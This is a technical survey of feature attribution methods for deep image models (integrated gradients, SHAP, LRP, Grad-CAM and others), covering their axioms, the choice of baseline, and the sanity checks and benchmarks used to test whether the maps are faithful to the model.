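# Attribution methods as tools for debugging, robustness analysis and rule extraction in deep models

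## What a pixel attribution is and how it is computed

An attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. The parts are pixels in an image, words in a sentence, or atoms in a molecule. The models are mostly deep neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions of learned weights. Nobody can usefully read those weights one by one, so an attribution describes what the network did in terms of the input, which people can look at. For an image, software usually overlays the numbers on the picture as a heatmap, called an attribution map or saliency map.

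A pixel attribution map can be hard to interpret. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a map that highlights the green background of a photograph that a network correctly labelled "goldfinch". The network may rely on foliage to recognise goldfinches, or the method that produced the map may be at fault. We can't tell which from the map alone, and much of the theory of attribution grew out of this ambiguity.

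### Inputs, outputs and baselines

A network can be written as a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers and returns one. For a colour image, the $n$ numbers are the red, green and blue values of all the pixels, and the returned number is the score of one class, such as "goldfinch". That score may be a probability or a logit, the raw score from which the network computes the probability. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution at an input $x$, relative to a baseline $x'$, as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. A pixel's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its three colour values.

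Attribution needs a baseline because saying that something caused an effect implies a comparison with what would have happened without it. A network cannot accept an image with a pixel missing, so the baseline represents the pixel's absence. For images, the baseline is usually an all-black picture. This choice causes considerable problems, which are discussed after the arithmetic.

### Why the slope at the input is not enough

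In a linear model, each input's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient. The closest equivalent to a coefficient in a deep network is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. The gradient × input method therefore computes the gradient at the image and multiplies it by the pixel values.

A network with a single input is enough to break the recipe. Let $\text{ReLU}(z)$ be $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise; most image networks use this function or something close to it. Sundararajan and colleagues take

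$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Moving from the baseline $x = 0$ to the input $x = 2$ raises the output by 1, and only $x$ could have caused the increase. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so the gradient attribution for $x$ is also 0, and multiplying it by the input still gives 0.

This is called saturation, and it occurs in full-sized networks too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tracks the output of Inception V4, a large image classifier, as a picture fades in from black. The score for the correct class rises early, while the picture is still dim, and then levels off. At full brightness, small changes to pixels therefore barely move the score, even when the network depends heavily on those pixels.

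### Integrated gradients

If the slope at the end of the climb is uninformative, one remedy is to add up the slopes along the whole climb. That is integrated gradients, or IG, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. It moves in a straight line from baseline to input, accumulates the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

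In the one-input example, the path is $2\alpha$. The slope of $f$ is 1 over the first half of the path, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so the integral of the slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives an attribution of $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output.

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points (a Riemann sum):

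$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The exact attributions must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so if the computed ones miss that total by much, $m$ should be raised. In the toy example, 20 steps put nine points on the slope (counting the kink as flat) and give an attribution of 0.90, while 100 steps give 0.98. The exact attributions add up to the required total for any baseline, so passing this check is evidence only that the arithmetic was done carefully.

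IG takes more computation than a single gradient because every step needs its own gradient. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, found a class of networks that avoid this extra computation. Removing the constant "bias" term from each layer of many common networks makes the output scale in proportion to the input. The gradient is then the same at every point on the path from a black image to the input, so gradient × input gives the same attribution as IG in one pass.

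### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could do much to show whether this sum is better than another. One such experiment erases the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the class score falls, but an image with erased pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training, and its score may fall for that reason alone. They could think of no experiment that would distinguish the model's errors from the attribution method's, so they wrote down properties that any reasonable method should have. Hesse and colleagues describe which methods have these properties.

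| Axiom | What it requires | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | no | yes |
| Dummy, or sensitivity (b) | A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with equal outputs on every input get equal attributions | yes | yes |
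| Linearity | The attributions for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$ | yes | yes |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ | no | yes |
| Symmetry | Two features that can swap places without changing the function, and that match in the input and match in the baseline, get equal attributions | yes | yes |

Some methods violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. The networks $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ and $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ have the same output for every $x_1$ and $x_2$, but subtract 1 at different points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass scores backwards through the layers, give the two networks different attributions at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2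 = 1$. IG gives them the same attributions because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole.

The 2017 proof of completeness assumed a function that is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this assumption is too weak, because the function must have a slope at almost every point of the path itself. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a crease where the two inputs are equal, and its partial slopes do not exist there. The straight path from baseline (0, 0) to input (1, 1) runs along this crease, so IG is undefined. Completeness holds for functions that are Lipschitz continuous (their steepness has an upper limit) and paths that do not run along creases.

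### Is IG the only answer?

The 2017 paper also argued that IG is the only method that satisfies the axioms. It claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from baseline to input that need not be straight, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. It also claimed that the straight line is the only path that satisfies symmetry as well. Both claims are false as stated but can be repaired.

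The claim about path methods relied on a theorem about cost sharing in economics, where $F$ is the cost of a project and each input is how much a participant asks for. Asking for more never lowers the cost, and no participant is charged a negative amount. Class scores are different because a brighter pixel may lower them. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that without these restrictions, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms, although the theorem excludes them. The paper adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if moving inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output, no attribution may be negative. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages over paths that never double back.

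Lerma and Lucas constructed a curved path that also satisfies symmetry, which constrains the path only when two features have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. They called this counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines because of it. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) add the requirement that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the attributions unchanged. Among methods that follow a single path without doubling back, only IG satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. They also prove that IG is unique under other sets of axioms, but still think it unlikely that a single best method exists.

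There is a uniqueness result, but it depends on which axioms one accepts. Researchers have also had practical reasons to use paths other than the straight line. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, note that a straight path introduces outlines and fine texture at the same rate and picks up noisy gradients, which show as speckle. Their path introduces the image's coarse structure first and still satisfies completeness.

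The restriction to a single path matters. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averaging over several paths can also satisfy all their axioms, and gave an example in which two methods that satisfy them disagree. The example uses the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight path the inputs are $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller and alone determines the output. IG therefore gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

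Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output that each input causes. If $x_1$ is switched first, the output stays at 0 because $\min(1, 0) = 0$. Switching $x_2$ then raises the output to 1, so $x_2$ is credited with the full change. In the other order, $x_1$ is credited with it, so each input's average is 1/2.

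Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which presents DeepLIFT, object that giving all the credit to the smaller input hides the fact that both are relevant. They have a point, since resetting either input to 0 would bring the output down to 0. But a small change to $x_2$ does nothing, so for someone who wants to know what is holding the output at 1, the answer is $x_1$. Neither pair of numbers shows that the function is a minimum, because an attribution divides credit among the inputs without describing how they combine.

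### Other ways to score a pixel

The most direct method is occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the score changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by moving a grey square across the picture. *Grad-CAM* (2016), though better known for the method in its title, also used occlusion, recording how far the class score fell at each position. It tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 gave the best compromise between sharpness and smoothness, so the map depends on a setting the user picks. Each position requires a separate run of the network. Occlusion also has trouble with saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. With both inputs at 1, removing either one changes nothing, so occlusion gives zero to both. IG, with a baseline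 of zero, gives each 1/2.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) approximates the network near one input with a simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier. The method samples inputs close to the one in question, records the network's prediction for each, and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to those predictions. It treats features with large coefficients as important. Since LIME needs only predictions, it works on models whose internals are inaccessible. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the samples may all land on the flat part of the function, in which case LIME fails sensitivity just as the gradient does, and that an image has so many pixels that exploring the neighbourhood takes a lot of computation. The fitting also involves chance, and *Why Should You Trust My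 Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty this adds to the explanation.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley values of the $\min$ example to machine learning. $n$ features can be switched on in $n!$ orders. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so exact computation is infeasible. Even with shortcuts, the amount of computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note, and much of the research on Shapley values concerns faster approximations. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that the input halfway through any ordering is a patchwork of real and baseline pixels, possibly unlike anything in the training data, and that the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its response to photographs.

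Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, a fixed rule divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, until the whole score has reached the pixels. This takes one backward pass. Hesse and colleagues point out that in ReLU networks, LRP without its adjustments for numerical stability reduces to gradient × input, and so has the same saturation problem. Yet gradient × input satisfies implementation invariance, while the version of LRP that Sundararajan and colleagues examined does not. LRP is evidently a family of rules, so a finding about one may not apply to the others.

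Grad-CAM highlights regions of an image rather than single pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score to weight each feature map and adds up the weighted maps. The sum, enlarged to the size of the image, is a coarse heatmap of the regions that count towards the class. The method works only on convolutional networks. For finer detail, its inventors multiplied the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues object that discarding these values can hide inputs that count against a class. Guided backpropagation is also one of the methods whose maps later turned out to depend surprisingly little on the network's learned weights.

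SmoothGrad is an addition to other attribution methods. It adds random noise to the image, computes an attribution map, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and averages the maps. The result has less speckle and looks better. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that this happens because neighbouring pixels no longer closely resemble each other once independent noise is added, so the network can't rely on one pixel to represent its neighbours, and the attribution spreads across them. If so, part of the smoothness comes from the noise rather than from how the network processes an ordinary photograph.

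### What the baseline does to a map

The IG formula multiplies everything by $x_i - x_i'$, so a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, this happens to every black pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels very probably help the network recognise it, and Lundstrom and colleagues mention a blackbird. The effect is more serious in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for photographs of skin because dark colour is a strong sign of melanoma, and the lesion would get almost no attribution. Changing the baseline's colour doesn't solve the problem, since a white baseline gives white pixels zero attribution.

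A black baseline is still defensible, because Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, and a black image has both. The second requirement is needed because a picture of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but an attribution measured from that picture would contain many traces of the microscope. A black pixel also contributes nothing by definition if black means "nothing there", but networks need not treat black that way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical record with an entry for blood sugar. A value of 0 would be fatal, yet with an all-zero baseline that value would get no share of the predicted risk.

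The same article compares several replacements. Setting each pixel to the value farthest from its actual one ensures that no difference is zero, but the resulting baseline contains a great deal of information about the image and hardly represents absence. A blurred copy of the image is more intuitive but favours edges and texture, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change under blurring. Random noise leaves gaps in the attribution wherever it happens to match the image. Averaging over many baselines fills these gaps, and if the baselines are training images, the method is called expected gradients. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses expected gradients to avoid treating any particular pixel value as unimportant. The method needs more samples to converge than IG with a single baseline.

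Kim and colleagues ran IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with three baselines and scored the maps on DiffID, where higher is better. IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Their own method, which uses a different integration path, scored 0.345 with black and 0.314 with blur. The new path thus more than doubles IG's score with the black baseline but barely improves it with the blurred one. Much of the straight path's apparent weakness therefore comes from the black baseline. These scores are somewhat suspect, though, because any test that removes pixels has to replace them with something, and the choice of replacement can affect the results. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

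That article ends without naming a best baseline, and looking for one may be a mistake, since two maps of the same image computed from different baselines may both be correct, as answers to different questions. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they use the blank background, and for DNA either the typical frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence itself. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which studies microscope slides of tumours, uses tumour-free slides as baselines so that the map shows what distinguishes diseased tissue from healthy tissue. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit baseline has the advantage of making clear which question is being asked. It also warns that the mean state of a physical system may never occur, and that a model's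 behaviour there can mislead.

People use these numbers in four main ways. They explain a single prediction to someone who has to act on it, such as a doctor grading a retinal scan. They debug models by tracing odd attributions back to a fault in the model or its data, as happened early on with a chemistry network. They attack models, or test their robustness, by using attributions to find where a model relies on the wrong words or pixels and then constructing inputs on which it fails. They also extract rules by collecting the features that score highly over many inputs, such as the phrases by which a network recognises a question whose answer is a number.

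## Tests of whether an attribution map reflects the model

All four of these uses need a map that describes the network, not just the photograph. As with the goldfinch map, an odd highlight may come from the network or from the attribution method. If the map for a chest X-ray highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, a developer needs to know which is at fault to decide whether to go through the training data or change the method. Nobody has a list of the true contributions to check the map against. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) says faulty methods escaped notice partly because it is easy to blame the network when a map looks unreasonable.

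A wrong attribution map is more dangerous when it looks right, because people are less likely to investigate it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and found that some were strikingly similar. An edge detector will outline the bird in a photograph, and a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird may mistake that outline for an explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, by checking for results that should follow if the map is faithful.

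### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should destroy an attribution map that reflects the model. Adebayo and colleagues computed a map on a trained network, randomized the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output), and recomputed the map. They then worked downwards until the whole network was random, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. One measure was rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from lowest attribution to highest. They computed it with and without the signs of the attributions. Another measure was SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

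The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a great deal, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because its maps barely changed. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had frozen the guided backpropagation maps for the early layers, so that part of the result was too harsh. In their own runs, however, the maps still didn't change when the last layer was randomized. The network decides between classes in that layer, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain the decision.

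IG gave an intermediate result. The bird remained recognisable in its maps after several stages of randomisation, but the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps, computed with signs, fell to zero almost at once. The bird stayed visible because IG multiplies gradients by the difference between pixel and baseline, which preserves the image's outline even when the gradients are random. Software that displays only the size of each attribution therefore hides the changes in sign caused by randomisation.

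Adebayo and colleagues saw the same thing in a companion test, in which they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network had learned nothing about digits that applied beyond its training set, but its IG maps still showed the digit clearly, and an analyst could have mistaken them for legitimate ones.

### Why some maps ignore the last layers

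Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in most methods that modify backpropagation, including common versions of LRP, and traced much of it to a fact about matrices. One LRP rule, LRP-α1β0, passes back only positive contributions. At each layer it multiplies the current scores by a matrix of shares, none of them negative. Take a toy network with two neurons in every layer and the same shares throughout:

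$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The explanation for "cat" starts with the whole score on the cat neuron, (1, 0). The scores are (0.67, 0.33) one layer down, (0.56, 0.44) two layers down, and (0.502, 0.498) five layers down. The explanation for "dog" starts at (0, 1) and is (0.498, 0.502) five layers down, which is practically the same. Without negative numbers, each layer can only average the scores, and repeated averaging removes the difference between them.

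The general theorem is that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1 if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close to parallel random vectors become when passed backwards through VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard convolutional networks, for 200 ImageNet images. For nearly every modified method, the vectors ended up almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. On one image, LRP-α1β0 gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

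DeepLIFT was the exception among the modified methods and did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues switched off that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. The basic LRP rule that reduces to gradient × input also avoids convergence, because it keeps negative values. A popular fix for LRP is to use this rule only for the final layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to the final layers, but only by brightening or dimming whole areas, because the fine detail still came from the earlier layers, where the attributions converged.

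Guided backpropagation needs another explanation because it discards negative values during the backward pass, so it isn't a plain matrix product. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory with milder assumptions that covers both guided backpropagation and LRP.

### The dispute over scoring

Researchers soon objected that a good method can fail the randomisation test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a good method may then produce similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would give. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso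 and a baboon, and only the photograph from one group of classes, here the espresso, determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but both halves on the random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attack the scoring itself. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

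$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, which makes the factor close to zero. Low similarity counts as success here, so a method that returned pure noise would get top marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, which may be part of why they pass so comfortably.

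Randomising layers also changes the model less than it seems to. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising that layer may leave much of the output intact. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34's 1,000 class scores before and after randomising one layer were substantially correlated, so a map that stays similar in that case is correct.

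Several of these critics helped to invent LRP, and their occlusion tests favoured LRP and guided backpropagation over IG and the gradient. Their argument about noise holds regardless, and it rules out using the similarity score to rank methods. But a rule that gives the same map for a cat and a dog is still flawed. Yona and Greenfeld's espresso result is compatible with that flaw too, because training on the pairs may have taught even the early layers to ignore baboons. For someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another, the most relevant check is whether the map changes when it is computed for a different class.

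### Deleting and inserting pixels

A deletion test blanks out pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly and a large area is good.

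Suppose an image is divided into four equal patches, A to D, and a network assigns probability 0.9 to the correct class. One attribution map ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Test and ranking | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Insertion, A B C D | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
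| Deletion, D C B A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Insertion, D C B A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The areas are calculated by joining the points with straight lines, with each patch counting for a quarter of the width. The first map scores best on both tests. The second and third rows have the same area because inserting patches in one order produces the same images, in reverse, as deleting them in the opposite order, as long as both tests use the same filler. Deletion thus checks whether the network needs the top-ranked pixels, and insertion checks whether it can do without the bottom-ranked ones, so a map may rank one group correctly and the other incorrectly.

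Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to erasing pixels fully applies, since the probability may fall only because the picture looks unnatural. Binder and colleagues filled the holes from a blurred copy, which keeps the picture closer to a real photograph, though it is still artificial.

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2018. According to *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), the experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on the modified images. Because these classifiers are trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy means the removed pixels must have carried information about the class. Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients (IG) and guided backpropagation did equally badly in Hooker's experiments, worse than a random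 ranking.

Comparing five methods at five levels of removal with ROAR requires training 25 networks, before any repeats. A more serious problem is that the new network isn't the one the map was made for. If the X-ray network relies entirely on the hospital marker, a faithful map will highlight the marker. With the marker removed, a new network will learn to use the lungs and may be just as accurate, so ROAR gives a correct map a low score. The holes can also reveal the class, since a hole in the shape of a bird still indicates a bird. ROAR measures which pixels hold information that a retrained network could not replace, but someone debugging a network usually wants to know which pixels that network used.

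### Boxes drawn by people

In another family of tests, people draw a box around the object, and the score is the share of the attribution that falls inside it. These tests are easy to run because many image collections already include boxes. But the box marks where a person would look. If a network recognises goldfinches by the foliage, a faithful map puts its attribution on the leaves and scores badly, while an edge detector that doesn't use the network at all may score well. The test therefore favours plausible maps and penalises faithful ones when the network has a fault that someone needs to find.

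*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) arranges four photographs in a mosaic, two from the class in question and two from other classes, and measures how much positive attribution lands on the two from that class. The test doesn't penalise a map for highlighting the background of those two photographs, which the network may be using. It assumes that evidence for a class lies mostly in that class's own pictures, which could be wrong if pictures of different classes share a background. Experimenters can get a firmer answer by planting a fault in the training data, or by building a network that cannot see part of its input.

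Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. They modified VGG16 so that the weights leading from the lower rows of its last feature maps were permanently zero, which meant that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, against 71.5% for the same design without this change. They then made pictures with two objects of the same class, one in the bottom 24% and one above it.

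Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the hidden strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues calculated the Euclidean norm of the map within the strip as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. On one of their two datasets, Grad-CAM scored 22.7 and EigenCAM, another CAM method, scored 51.7. A uniform map would score 49, so Grad-CAM does favour the visible part, but only HiResCAM achieved the correct score of 0. A box test would have credited Grad-CAM with finding the hidden object.

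The error arises because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, its average gradient over all positions. Suppose a feature map has activity 1 everywhere, while the gradient is 0.4 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The average gradient is 0.2, so Grad-CAM assigns 0.2 to both halves. HiResCAM multiplies activity by gradient at each position and assigns 0.4 to the upper half and 0 to the lower half. In a ResNet-50, the layer after the last feature maps averages over positions, as Sixt and colleagues point out, so every position in a feature map has the same gradient and this error shouldn't arise there. Grad-CAM had passed the weight randomisation test, so that test evidently does not detect this error.

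### An impossibility theorem

These tests compare methods with one another. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether people can use a certain kind of attribution to answer their questions about a model at all. Two typical questions are whether the output would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly, and whether the output depends on that feature, such as the pixels of a watermark, near a given input.

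The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. Completeness is the axiom from the first table, except that the average output over several baselines may replace the output at one. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. There are two further assumptions:

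- The baseline must put some weight on values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image does this for any pixel that isn't nearly black.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks qualify.

Even with a single feature, an attribution that satisfies completeness can fail to distinguish models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls with slope −1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

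Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to distinguish. They state the result in terms of a statistical test. Its specificity is the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour and its sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only complete and linear attributions,

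$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip already reaches the limit, with 0.5 and 0.5. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature is irrelevant near that input.

Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether attributions fail outside this worst case. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ random, they show that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time under mild conditions on the baseline. They also trained networks on three image datasets and five tabular datasets, and compared attributions with the actual effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP were near chance almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance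 on images.

The image result is less damning than it sounds, because the features were single pixels, and changing one pixel by a tenth of its range hardly affects most classifiers. Users generally read a map by region, which the experiment did not test. IG was also never defined to answer this question, since it divides up the difference in output between the input and a baseline that may be far away. But people do use such numbers to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

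The theorem leaves several routes open. For linear models the attributions do identify the behaviour. For a small enough change, the gradient answers the question correctly, and the gradient is not a complete method. One can also change the feature and watch the output. Suppose a feature either has no effect or moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, and the model's slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ evaluations of the model, Bilodeau and colleagues' test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

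$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five evaluations give 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and a watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for over 90%. It is therefore feasible to test a suspicion about one small region, but not to search a whole image without one.

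Equally accurate models may rely on different members of a group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can then meet all of the paper's three requirements, which include faithfulness to the model and stability. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so retraining a network may legitimately change its attribution maps.

### Do rankings carry over?

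*Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) concludes that existing evaluations don't compare maps fairly or meaningfully. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a larger benchmark, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, which tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base (a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches) and the image half of CLIP (which learned to match pictures with captions). They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets, and scored only images that the network had classified correctly.

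The overall ranks in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* are hard to use. Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 2.67 in the paper but 4.50 in the supplement. Two of the six measures also have identical values throughout, so one measure effectively counts twice. The raw scores in the supplement are more informative. Each cell below gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

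| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-Base, ImageNet | CLIP, ImageNet | ResNet-50, blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 / 0.165 | 0.525 / 0.138 | 0.384 / 0.248 | 0.099 / 0.094 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 / 0.083 | 0.406 / 0.142 | 0.360 / 0.067 | 0.186 / 0.045 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.501 / 0.058 | 0.493 / 0.150 | 0.397 / 0.068 | 0.149 / 0.031 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 / 0.056 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 | 0.115 / 0.070 |
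| IG | 0.320 / 0.055 | 0.404 / 0.143 | 0.298 / 0.068 | 0.160 / 0.029 |
| Guided IG (path adapts to gradients) | 0.279 / 0.038 | 0.390 / 0.068 | 0.307 / 0.065 | 0.132 / 0.030 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 / 0.073 | 0.354 / 0.192 | 0.289 / 0.145 | 0.104 / 0.083 |
| Gradient | 0.187 / 0.086 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 | 0.180 / 0.040 |
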